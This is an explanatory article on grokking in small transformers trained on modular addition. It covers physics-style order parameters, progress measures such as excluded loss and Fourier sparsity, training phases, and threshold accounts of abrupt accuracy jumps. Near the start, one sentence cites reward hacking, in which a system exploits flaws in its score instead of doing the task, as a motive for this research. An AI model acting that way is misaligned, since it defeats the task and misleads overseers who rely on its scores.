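# Order parameters for grokking, and which internal measures jump or change smoothly

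## What is grokking, and what would count as an order parameter for it?

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training data early but generalizes to unseen data only much later, often abruptly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the pattern in *Grokking*. They trained small networks on tables of arithmetic and kept training long after the networks had every training example right. Accuracy on the held-out examples stayed near chance for a long time, then rose to nearly 100%.

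The late, steep rise in test accuracy resembles water freezing, and researchers soon borrowed the terms "phase transition" and "order parameter" from physics to describe it. They also began to look inside the networks for quantities that change before test accuracy does. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) motivates this search with the fact that some behaviours appear abruptly as models grow, including reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its score instead of doing the task. An internal quantity that changes earlier and more smoothly could make such shifts easier to understand and perhaps to predict. Arithmetic networks are convenient for this search because researchers know the correct rule in advance and can run the whole experiment on a single GPU.

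### The standard experiment

Most of this work uses addition modulo a prime number P. The task is to add two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and P − 1, and keep the remainder after division by P. For P = 113, the addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 cells. The experimenter trains the network on a random share of the cells, called the training fraction, and uses the rest as the test set. Both sets come from the same table, so a network that fits the training cells but fails on the others has not learned the rule.

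The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input shows that 5 lies between 4 and 6, so the network can learn the structure of the numbers only from the equations in which they occur. It can fit those equations either by memorizing the answers or by computing them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, illustrates the difference with addition modulo 5 and three training examples: 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table and a network that computes the sum both get these three right, but the table has no answer for 2 + 4, which the network correctly computes as 1.

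Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, on 30% of the table for P = 113, or about 3,830 pairs. Its attention layer combines the two input symbols, and a layer of 512 simple units (neurons) processes the result. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each a single update computed from the whole training set. Training accuracy quickly reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose to near 100%. The same thing happened with other random seeds, architectures and primes.

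The best-known grokking curve has a much longer delay. Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy (accuracy on the held-out cells) showed very little sign of generalization until 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. This task is closely related to modular addition. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of one fixed number, so apart from zero, division modulo 97 is subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed.

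The amount of training data controls the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. When Power and colleagues trained networks to compose permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the table as training data, each percentage point they removed raised the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40–50%. The time to fit the training data hardly changed. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rise nearly together, and there is little or no grokking. But on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorized their examples and did not generalize within the training budget, even with 95% of the table as training data.

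Saying when a network generalizes also requires a threshold, such as 95% or 99% test accuracy. The onset of generalization is the first step at which test accuracy passes that threshold. Zhao defines the grokking delay as that step divided by the step at which training accuracy passes the same threshold, and points out that moving the threshold from 95% to 99% can change the reported delay.

### Logits, loss, weight decay and Fourier components

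For each pair (a, b), the network outputs P numbers called logits, one for each possible answer, and predicts the answer with the largest logit. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the largest logit among the wrong answers, so accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin.

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss and affects accuracy only indirectly. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer, where each answer's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers has a loss of log 113, about 4.7. A confident wrong answer gives a higher loss, which is why the validation loss in the division run of Power and colleagues rose between about 100 and 100,000 steps before it fell. The finished network of Nanda and colleagues had a test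 loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Loss can therefore change a lot both before and after accuracy changes.

Weight decay steadily pulls every weight towards zero. At each step, AdamW, the optimizer that both groups used for most of their runs, multiplies every weight by one minus the learning rate times the decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, each weight loses 0.1% per step, so a weight with no gradient from the loss would halve in about 700 steps. Once the training loss is close to zero, weight decay keeps changing the network and favours solutions that fit the data with smaller weights. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed for generalization, compared with most other interventions they tried. Nanda and colleagues report that their networks did not grok modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other regularization. This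 seems to conflict with the million-step division run, which used no weight decay. The two experiments differ in the operation, the network and the length of training, so the safest reading is that weight decay greatly speeds up grokking in these small transformers but may not always be necessary.

The last tool is the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks any list of P numbers, at positions 0 to P − 1, into a sum of waves that each complete a whole number k of cycles over the list. For P = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies plus a constant, and the transform gives the strength of each. A list that looks irregular may be the sum of only a few waves.

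Waves matter here because they turn addition into rotation. Write w = 2πk/P. Then

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and a similar identity holds for the sine. A network that represents a and b as cosines and sines can therefore get the cosine and sine of the sum by multiplying and adding. Nanda and colleagues took their trained network apart and found this procedure in it. The logit for each answer c is approximately a weighted sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)), and every term reaches its maximum when c is the correct answer. One frequency would separate the answers very poorly, since the best wrong answer would score cos(2π/113), or 0.998, against 1 for the right one. Several frequencies together peak only at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Their main network used five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are its key frequencies.

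### Order parameters in physics

In physics, an order parameter is a number that measures how ordered a material is. For a piece of iron, it is the magnetization, which measures how much the atoms' magnetic moments line up. Above the Curie temperature, the moments point in all directions and cancel, so the magnetization is zero when there is no outside field. Below that temperature, they align and the magnetization is no longer zero. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter changes to move the iron from one phase to the other. More generally, an order parameter is a scalar that is small in one phase and large in the other, and its behaviour at the boundary defines the type of transition.

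At a first-order transition the order parameter jumps, usually with two competing states. When water boils, for example, its density drops abruptly from liquid to vapour, and the two coexist during boiling. At a continuous transition the order parameter changes without a jump, but its curve has a corner at the boundary. The magnetization of cooling iron, for example, starts to grow from exactly zero at the Curie temperature. A crossover has neither a jump nor a corner. When water is heated under very high pressure, its density falls smoothly, perhaps steeply, from liquid-like to gas-like, with no boundary between the two.

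All three definitions refer to the limit of infinite size. In a finite system, every jump and corner is rounded off, so a first-order transition, a continuous transition and a crossover can all look like the same steep, smooth curve. The difference appears only as the system grows, when the curve steepens without limit at a true transition but stays rounded at a crossover. A lump of iron has so many atoms that it can be treated as infinite in practice, but a table of 113 × 113 sums is far too small for that.

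### Why the borrowed words need care

Each point on a magnetization curve describes iron that has settled at a fixed temperature, whereas nearly every point on a grokking curve describes a network that is still changing, because the horizontal axis is training time. The grokking curve also comes from only one or a few finite networks. Zhao likewise cautions that the grokking experiment has no built-in infinite-size limit, so "phase transition" needs an operational meaning before anyone can test whether grokking is one.

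Supercooled water shows how much the two kinds of curve can differ. Water a few degrees below its freezing point can stay liquid for a long time and then turn to ice very quickly. A plot of the amount of ice against time would show a long wait and a steep rise, much like a grokking curve. Yet freezing is a first-order transition because liquid and ice differ in density at the freezing point, regardless of how quickly a particular sample freezes. Slow stirring or a different container would change the plot against time but not the type of transition.

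There is also a simple mathematical reason why a training curve cannot settle the question. Let θ stand for all the weights of the network, and let one update move them to θ − ηu, where η is the learning rate and u the direction of the update. For any smooth function m of the weights, one update changes m by approximately

−η ∇m(θ) · u,

where ∇m is the gradient of m. Halve the learning rate and the change per step halves too. In the limit of small steps, the weights trace a continuous path and so does every smooth function of them. This covers the loss, the size of the weights, the strength of each Fourier component and nearly everything else that researchers have proposed to track. Large steps can make such a quantity lurch from one step to the next, but the lurch shrinks with the step size. (Accuracy is an exception because it counts correct answers, and counting applies a threshold to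 the logits.)

A "jump" during training can therefore only mean a change that is fast compared with the wait before it. A logarithmic time axis can make a slower change look like a jump. In the division run of Power and colleagues, validation accuracy began to move at roughly 100,000 steps and came close to 100% at close to a million. The rise looks sudden on their logarithmic plot, but it took about nine times as many steps as the wait.

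However steep the curve from one network is, it is not evidence for or against a phase transition in the physicist's sense, because small training steps guarantee a smooth curve whatever happens at infinite size. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking arises from gradual amplification of a mechanism "rather than being a sudden shift", which is a claim about the pace of change within a run. This is informative, since the network could have assembled the mechanism in a burst just before test accuracy rose, but it leaves open whether networks at the end of training fall into two sharply separated phases as the training fraction varies.

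That question requires a different plot, with the training fraction or weight decay on the horizontal axis as the control parameter. Each network trains until it settles, and the vertical axis shows the candidate's final value. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the training fraction as the control parameter and the prime modulus P as the system size. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) also uses the modulus as the size, rather than the number of neurons.

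If each percentage point of data removed adds 40–50% to the time a run takes to settle, then going from 30% to 25% of the table multiplies that time by roughly five to eight. A fixed training budget will cut off the slower runs before they settle, and the experimenter may mistake the limit of the budget for a phase boundary. A longer budget would then move the apparent boundary. Claims about a critical training fraction are therefore unreliable without some check that the fraction stays the same when training continues.

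### What a candidate has to do

A proposed order parameter should pass five tests. The first three and the last follow Zhao's account fairly closely, and the fourth is the control experiment that the others require.

1. It separates the two regimes. The value is low in a network that has memorized its examples and high in one that computes the rule, or the other way round, and the gap is wide compared with the scatter between runs. Magnetization is exactly zero in the disordered phase, but for networks "small" and "large" will have to do.

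2. It is not the metric being explained. Test accuracy separates memorizing from generalizing networks perfectly, since that is how researchers tell them apart, and for the same reason it explains nothing. Bi and colleagues go further and rule out training loss and test accuracy altogether, because these describe the network's output and not the geometry of its internal representations.

3. It is tied to the mechanism. For modular addition this means some connection to the waves that the trained network uses. A quantity could rise alongside test accuracy in every run and still be a by-product.

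4. It stays low in networks that never generalize. The networks that memorized x³ + xy² + y are natural controls, and so are networks trained on too little data. If a measure moves in those runs as much as it does in runs that grok, then it tracks long training, or weight decay, and not generalization.

5. It sharpens with size. As the task grows, the change from low to high takes place over a narrower range of the control parameter. Without this there is no way to tell a transition from a crossover.

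The second item's ban on output measures is a little too strict as a general rule. It makes sense when studying what changed inside the network, which is the usual question about grokking. But someone who only wants to know whether the error on unseen data becomes discontinuous in the training fraction at infinite size can plot that error.

Measures tied to the mechanism are hard to apply to tasks with no known solution. Fourier measures, for example, fit modular addition closely because researchers know which waves to look for. Bi and colleagues instead use the spectral head–tail contrast, which needs no such knowledge. They record the network's internal activations on held-out inputs, find the directions in which these vary most, and take the logarithm of the ratio of the variance in the top five directions to the variance in all the rest. The measure works for any task, but it reveals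 less about the mechanism, since activations can concentrate in a few directions for reasons unrelated to a correct rule.

Order parameters and control parameters are also easier to confuse here than in a magnet. Weight decay is a control parameter because the experimenter sets it, while the weight norm, the overall size of the weights, is measured. *Omnigrok* (2022) places the solutions that overfit the training data above a critical norm, which makes the norm look like a candidate order parameter. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) treats it as a control parameter that determines the delay before generalization. A quantity can be either, depending on whether the experimenter measures it or sets it, so experimenters have to make clear which they are doing.

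A progress measure is a quantity computed during training that tracks the network's approach to the generalizing solution. Nanda and colleagues took the idea from Barak and colleagues (2022), who looked for metrics that improve smoothly and move before the visible change. Unlike an order parameter, a progress measure needs no limit of infinite size and no phase boundary. It can be useful for following a run and still fail as an order parameter, for instance because it also drifts in networks that never generalize. Conversely, an order parameter that stayed flat until the moment of change would classify the transition correctly but give no warning of it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures follow the network towards the solution but do not come with a critical value that would predict when test accuracy will rise.

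The main candidates differ in what is needed to compute them. Restricted loss measures how well the network does using only the key-frequency part of its logits. Excluded loss measures how well it does on its training data when that part is removed. Both depend on the key frequencies, which the experimenter reads off the network after training has ended. They can be used to reconstruct a run from saved copies of the weights but not, on their own, to give warning during training. The other candidates require only the network at a given step.

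| Candidate | Computed from | Needs the finished network? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | Logits with only the key-frequency part kept | Yes, to identify the key frequencies |
| Excluded loss | Logits with the key-frequency part removed, scored on the training pairs | Yes, to identify the key frequencies |
| Fourier sparsity (Gini coefficient) | How unevenly the weights spread over the Fourier frequencies | No, but it assumes that waves are the right basis |
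| Weight norm | The squares of all the weights, added up | No |
| Effective rank | The exponential of the entropy of a matrix's normalized singular values | No |
| Spectral entropy | The normalized entropy of the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance | No |
| Spectral head–tail contrast | The five largest of those eigenvalues against the rest, on held-out inputs | No |
| Synergy | Information that a group of neurons carries jointly and its members do not carry separately | No |

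## What do restricted loss, excluded loss and Fourier sparsity show during training?

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their trained network adds modulo 113 before they defined restricted loss, excluded loss and their measure of Fourier sparsity. These measures track how much of the finished algorithm is present at earlier points in training, so they are only as reliable as the description of that algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues checked in some detail.

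### How the trained network adds

The network reads three symbols (a, b and an equals sign) and produces its 113 logits at the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues call its procedure Fourier multiplication. For each key frequency k, with w = 2πk/113, it works like this:

1. The embedding matrix, which holds 128 weights for each input number, turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The network does not have to calculate a cosine here. It only has to store the right values for each of the 113 symbols.
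2. The attention layer and the neurons multiply these waves and combine the products into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. The output weights turn these two numbers into a score for every possible answer c, using the identity cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc). For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this step only needs scaling and adding.
4. The same weights add up the scores from all the key frequencies, which gives the logit for c.

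Multiplication is the hard part, because a weight matrix can only scale and add. Some of it happens in the attention layer, where each of the four heads takes a weighted average of the information about a and b, with weights that depend on the inputs. In one head, the weight on a is very nearly 0.5 plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b, both with k = 35. This formula explains 99% of the variance in the weight. The information being averaged also consists mainly of waves with k = 35, so the head multiplies one wave by another. A second head does the same with k = 52, while the other two mostly amplify the embedded waves.

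The frequencies in step 4 correct for one another. For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 with k = 14, almost as much as the right answer's 1, but −0.990 with k = 35. If all five key frequencies counted equally, this wrong answer would total about 1.4 and the right one would total 5.

### Evidence that the network relies on these waves

The trained weights have the structure that the procedure needs. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six are noticeably strong in the embedding matrix, and the later layers use five of those, the key frequencies. The matrix that maps neurons to logits, which Nanda and colleagues call W_L, consists almost entirely of a sine and a cosine wave for each key frequency, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity.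 A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each key frequency, explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depends on these waves to get its answers right, since a good fit does not prove that it does. They removed or replaced parts of the finished network (ablation) and measured the loss again.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
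|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) parts of the neurons' activity | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity that W_L reads | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

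Three of these changes lower the loss by 50% to 77%, but the improvement is tiny in absolute terms because a network with a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ already gives the right answer a probability of about 99.99998%. The last two rows are stronger evidence. Keeping the ten directions leaves the network essentially perfect, while removing them makes it worse than guessing evenly, which would give a loss of 4.7. Similarly, removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raises the loss significantly, while removing any one of the other 51 does no harm.

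Four more runs with different random seeds gave similar results, although each used a different set of three or four key frequencies. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the others lowered it from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Nanda and colleagues also varied the amount of data, the number of layers and the prime. All their networks that were trained with weight decay and generalized used some version of Fourier multiplication, though networks can learn other algorithms for the same task. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which compares learning rules, cites this computation as prior work and uses it to check its own networks.

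### How to compute the measures

Restricted and excluded loss both start from a two-dimensional Fourier transform of the logits. For each possible answer c, the network produces one logit for every input pair (a, b), and these logits form a 113 × 113 table. The transform rewrites the table as a sum of 12,769 patterns, each the product of a wave or constant in a and a wave or constant in b. Each pattern's coefficient gives its strength.

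To calculate restricted loss at some point in training:

1. Run the network on all 12,769 pairs and collect the logits.
2. Apply the two-dimensional transform to the table for each answer c.
3. Set every coefficient to zero except the constant and 20 others. These are the four products cos(wa)cos(wb), sin(wa)sin(wb), sin(wa)cos(wb) and cos(wa)sin(wb) for each of the five key frequencies, which are the ingredients of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
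4. Transform back and calculate the cross-entropy loss from the altered logits.

Excluded loss uses the same transform but reverses step 3 by setting the key-frequency coefficients to zero and keeping everything else. It is computed on the training pairs only.

Each logit is the sum of a key part, made of the key-frequency waves, and a remainder. Restricted loss is computed from the key part alone, and excluded loss from the remainder alone. A network that has only memorized its training pairs spreads the stored information over thousands of patterns, so deleting the 20 key-frequency patterns should hardly matter, and excluded loss should stay close to the training loss. In a network that relies on Fourier multiplication, deleting those 20 patterns removes the computation itself, so a *rise* in excluded loss counts as progress.

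It also matters that the loss is computed on the training pairs. A network that has only memorized those pairs fails on the test pairs no matter what is deleted from it, so only the training pairs can show whether the network still gets its right answers from memory.

Step 1 requires the logits for the test pairs as well as the training pairs, because the transform needs the complete table. It does not use the correct answers for the test pairs. Computing the full table takes little compute in modular addition, where it has fewer than 13,000 cells, but would be impossible for a task whose inputs can't all be listed.

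Fourier sparsity comes from the weights and not from the logits. Nanda and colleagues apply a one-dimensional transform to the embedding matrix, along the 113 input numbers, and measure the size of each wave component. They do the same for W_L along the 113 possible answers. They then calculate the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, of each list of sizes. For n sizes in increasing order, x₁ to xₙ, it is

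G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σᵢ xᵢ).

The coefficient is 0 when all components are equally strong and approaches 1 when one dominates. If five of the 56 frequencies were equally strong and the rest were absent, the coefficient would be 1 − 5/56, or 0.91. Calculating it does not require knowing the key frequencies.

Alongside these, Nanda and colleagues tracked the sum of squared weights, since weight decay acts directly on it.

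### The three phases

Nanda and colleagues divide the main run into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup, followed by a stable stretch until training ends at epoch 40,000. ("Circuit" is the usual word for the part of a network that carries out a particular computation.)

| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
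| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | Flat, still high | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Bends and keeps falling |
| Gini coefficients | Nearly flat | Rise slowly | Rise sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | Rises | Falls gently | Falls sharply |

During memorization, excluded loss falls together with training loss because the network is learning its training pairs without the waves it will later depend on. Restricted loss stays high because the key part of the logits does not yet contain anything useful. In all five runs with this set-up, memorization was over by around epoch 1,400.

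Circuit formation covers most of the plateau, and training and test loss barely change during its 8,000 epochs. Excluded loss rises throughout. The network keeps getting its training pairs right, but it relies less and less on stored answers and more and more on the waves. Nanda and colleagues think weight decay probably drives this change, because the sum of squared weights falls at the same time. Fourier multiplication can reach a given training loss with smaller weights than a lookup table can, so weight decay favours any step towards it.

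Test loss stays high during this phase because the remainder is still present. On a training pair, the key part and the remainder both point to the correct answer. On a test pair, the key part may already point to the correct answer, but the remainder adds an arbitrary pattern of logits left over from memorization, which at first outweighs the key part. Nanda and colleagues checked this by measuring accuracy with only the key frequencies kept. This accuracy improves before ordinary test accuracy does, so the network could already generalize to some extent if the rest of its logits were removed.

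In cleanup, the remainder shrinks. The network can now use the waves to answer the training pairs, so the stored answers bring little benefit but still add to the sum of squared weights. Weight decay removes them, the sum drops sharply, and test loss drops with it. Surprisingly, this steep improvement on the test set comes at the end of the process, after the generalizing mechanism has been growing for thousands of epochs.

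The other four runs went through the same phases, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup differed between runs. Two-layer transformers had a similar excluded-loss curve, but their training was messier, with sudden loss spikes that Nanda and colleagues attribute to the optimizer.

### Not every internal measure is smooth

The usual summary of this work, that smooth internal progress underlies a sudden change in behaviour, describes excluded loss well. Excluded loss starts to rise about 8,000 epochs before test loss drops and has levelled off by the time of the drop.

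The other curves fit the summary less well. Restricted loss begins to fall early, but it has an inflection point just as test loss starts to drop. The Gini coefficients rise slowly for most of the run, then steeply during cleanup, at the same time as test performance improves. The sum of squared weights also changes at a different rate once cleanup begins.

Restricted loss keeps falling after epoch 9,400. If the circuit were complete by then and cleanup only removed leftovers, the key part of the logits would stay the same, and so would restricted loss. Some of the fall may mean little, because a network that already answers correctly can lower its loss just by making all its logits larger, and each additional 2.3 in the margin divides the loss by about ten. But the fall at least shows that the key part is still changing while the remainder disappears, so circuit formation and cleanup overlap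 more than their names suggest. The boundaries between phases are also partly a matter of convention. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), for example, splits grokking into one memorization phase and two generalization phases.

Nanda and colleagues speculate that the pace changes because the parts of a circuit are only useful together. A wave in the embedding lowers the loss only if later layers multiply it and read it off, which they can't do until the embedding contains a wave. While every part is weak, improving any one of them hardly helps, so the gradients are small. As the parts grow, each makes the others more useful, and all of them grow faster. On this account, a circuit would form slowly at first and then quickly, even without any memorized answers to remove.

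"Gradual" fairly describes the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, but it fits the next 4,600 less well, because several internal quantities then change quickly along with test loss. The run therefore supports a weaker claim than the usual summary makes. At least one internal measure changes slowly and well before behaviour does, while others change mostly when behaviour does.

### Do the measures stay put when the network fails to generalize?

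Nanda and colleagues plotted excluded loss for a typical run without weight decay, in which the network memorized its training pairs and never generalized. Excluded loss did not rise, as expected of a good measure. This suggests that the network never started to build the circuit.

The control removes both weight decay and generalization, so a measure that responded only to weight decay would also pass it. Networks trained with weight decay on only 10% or 20% of the table would be a better comparison, because they also failed to generalize after 40,000 epochs.

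The Gini coefficient can also be low in a network that generalizes almost perfectly. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. With half of the neurons off at each step, all three networks exceeded 99.95% test accuracy. Their embedding matrices had Gini coefficients of only 0.20 to 0.26, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for one-layer networks trained with weight decay on 40–90% of the same table.

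The dropout networks had still learned to use waves, since cosine terms at their key frequencies explained 86–89% of the variance in their logits. But their weights also still contained unused frequencies. The Gini coefficient therefore seems to measure how thoroughly training has removed unused frequencies, which would explain why it rises mainly during cleanup. It separates memorizing from generalizing networks only when the type of regularization stays the same, so it is a poor order parameter for grokking in general.

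### Limits of the measures

Restricted and excluded loss can be computed only after training has finished, because they depend on the key frequencies, which differ from seed to seed. Nanda and colleagues identified these frequencies by taking the Fourier transform of W_L in the finished network and selecting those with non-trivial coefficients.

In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues partly avoid this problem by calculating excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. This needs no finished network, and they report that the curves look broadly similar. *Where Grokking Happens* (Yang, 2026) also suggests that the important frequencies are visible before the network generalizes. It studied two-layer transformers on addition modulo 47 and picked out frequencies from networks that had memorized their training pairs but had at most 35% accuracy on the rest.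 Those frequencies accounted for much of the later improvement. The need for a finished network is therefore less of an obstacle than the original method implies, although identifying the frequencies early does not reveal when test accuracy will rise.

Deciding which frequencies count as "key" also takes some judgement. The choice is easy with P = 113, where five frequencies stand out, but harder with small primes. *Grokking Can Be Steered* trained networks on addition modulo 31, kept only the strongest input frequencies, and counted how many a network needed to recover 95% of its test accuracy. The average was 6.7 for networks trained in the standard way and 9.3 for those trained with an alternative learning rule. P = 31 has only 15 frequencies, so the key ones make up around half of them, and removing them deletes a much larger share of whatever else the network has stored than with P =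 113.

Both losses also describe the whole network's output. If excluded loss rises, the logits depend more on the key waves, but the rise could come from changes in the embedding, the attention layers or the neurons. Yang made this criticism and tried to separate the contributions by switching off different combinations of components before and after generalization. As a baseline, Yang used matched networks with too little data to generalize. In all 12 pairs, every type of component contributed more to the test predictions after generalization. The gains averaged 0.99 bits per example for the embeddings, 1.01 for attention and 0.85 for the neurons. Neither loss could have shown that the gains were spread across all three types.

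These measures are specific to one task, which is their most serious limit. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand a very small network, and the result applies to sums that a network computes with waves. Adapting the measures to another task does not guarantee an early signal. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) adapted restricted loss to the task of judging whether two numbers have the same parity, and it began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss.

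### How reviews of 2026 describe the result

Zhao presents the work as a lesson about hidden progress, in which accuracy is almost binary while the network's internal statistics change smoothly. This usual summary leaves out the sharp rise in the Gini coefficients and the bend in restricted loss.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) word this more carefully in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of research on the inner workings of neural networks. They too describe a generalizing circuit that grows gradually during the plateau, followed by the removal of the memorizing components. But they use "phase transition" for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, without assuming that the shift is discontinuous or that behaviour and structure change at the same time. In defining a progress measure, they also note that researchers typically derive one in hindsight from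 the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

Barez and colleagues regard grokking as the most complete demonstration of such measures so far. They caution that nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of changes in behaviour is retrospective, and that researchers would have to predict some transitions in advance to show that the warnings are reliable. They add that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative findings from grokking carry over to large-scale language model training, which differs in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over each example.

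## Why can an internal measure change smoothly while test accuracy jumps?

In Nanda and colleagues' main run, excluded loss rose for about 8,000 epochs while test performance barely moved. Such a gap has three plausible explanations. Accuracy may jump because it applies a threshold to a quantity that improves steadily. What remains of memorization may outweigh the generalizing part of the network on unseen inputs. Or the generalizing part may grow at a rate proportional to its size, so that it stays tiny for a long time and then quickly becomes dominant. All three can be true of the same run, but they predict different test loss curves.

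### Accuracy is a threshold on the margin

A test pair counts as correct if its margin is positive, whatever its size. Suppose the margins of the test pairs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and training raises their mean at a constant rate from −20s to +20s. Test accuracy is the share of the distribution above zero.

| Mean margin | Share of the run completed | Test accuracy |
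|---|---|---|
| −20s | 0% | 0% |
| −5s | 37.5% | 0.00003% |
| −2s | 45% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +2s | 55% | 98% |
| +20s | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy goes from 2% to 98% in a tenth of the run, even though the mean margin rises at a constant rate throughout. Accuracy jumps because the spread of the margins is small compared with the distance their mean travels. If the mean only moved from one standard deviation below zero to one above, accuracy would climb gradually from 16% to 84% over the whole run.

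Modular addition tends to produce a narrow distribution of margins. The waves give each answer c a score that depends only on a + b − c, so the key part of the logits produces nearly the same margin for every pair. A task with both easy and hard examples would have a wider distribution, and its accuracy would rise more gradually. Zhao gives an extreme illustration, in which the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example while accuracy stays at zero, because one wrong answer always remains slightly more probable.

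The best-known version of this argument is about language models. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, and *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes this mainly to the choice of metric. If a model gets each token (a word or part of a word) right with probability p, the probability that it gets all L tokens of an answer right is roughly p^L. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this probability rises from 3% to 59% for a five-token answer, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line from 2.5 to 0.5.

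Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. The apparent jump became steady improvement when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens. More test questions showed that even the smallest models performed above chance. They also reviewed the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, and found that more than 92% appeared under two metrics. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability and zero otherwise.

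Only part of this applies to grokking. An answer in modular addition is a single token, so the exponent L has no effect, but the threshold still does. Schaeffer and colleagues also compared models of different sizes rather than one model at different points in training. Their remedy of replacing accuracy with a continuous metric and checking whether the jump disappears still applies.

Replacing accuracy with a continuous measure does not always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on language models saved at different points in training, using two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the squared error of the predicted probabilities all began to improve only after the model's general training loss had fallen below a certain level.

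### A model in which the threshold explains the whole effect

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found a form of grokking that comes entirely from the definition of accuracy. In their simplest setup, a student model learns to copy a teacher model from random inputs. Both models compute a weighted sum of the inputs, so there is no lookup table or algorithm to discover. The student's answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a chosen threshold ε.

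The mathematics is simple enough to solve exactly. Let D be the difference between the student's weights and the teacher's. Training shrinks D separately along each direction of the input space, according to

D(t) = D(0) e^(−2η₀νt),

where η₀ sets the learning speed and ν is the variance of the training inputs in that direction. The student is slow to learn directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. These directions also contribute little to the training loss, which weights each squared error by ν. The test loss weights all directions equally, so it falls more slowly.

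The size of this gap depends on λ, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. For λ below 1, the test loss late in training is 1/(1 − √λ)² times the training loss. At λ = 0.81 this factor is 100. For λ above 1, the training inputs do not vary in some directions, and without weight decay the student never learns those directions.

Accuracy is a fixed function of the loss L, the same for training and test data:

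accuracy = erf(√(ε/2L)),

where erf is the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve. Accuracy reaches 95% when the loss falls to ε/4. The training loss gets there first. At λ = 0.81, the test loss then has to shrink by another factor of 100, and the time this takes is the grokking delay. For very small ε, the delay is

log(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η₀(1 − √λ)²),

which grows without limit as λ approaches 1. Simulations with 1,000 input dimensions agreed closely with the theory.

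The student doesn't change abruptly when its loss passes ε/4. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is an artifact of how they define accuracy and involves no change from memorizing to understanding. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), written at the same time, also found grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, which don't use neural networks either.

The linear model explains the delay better than it explains how abruptly accuracy rises. By the accuracy formula, the loss has to fall by a factor of about 170 for accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%. This is more than the factor of 100 that accounts for the delay at λ = 0.81, so if the loss decays exponentially, the rise takes slightly longer than the delay.

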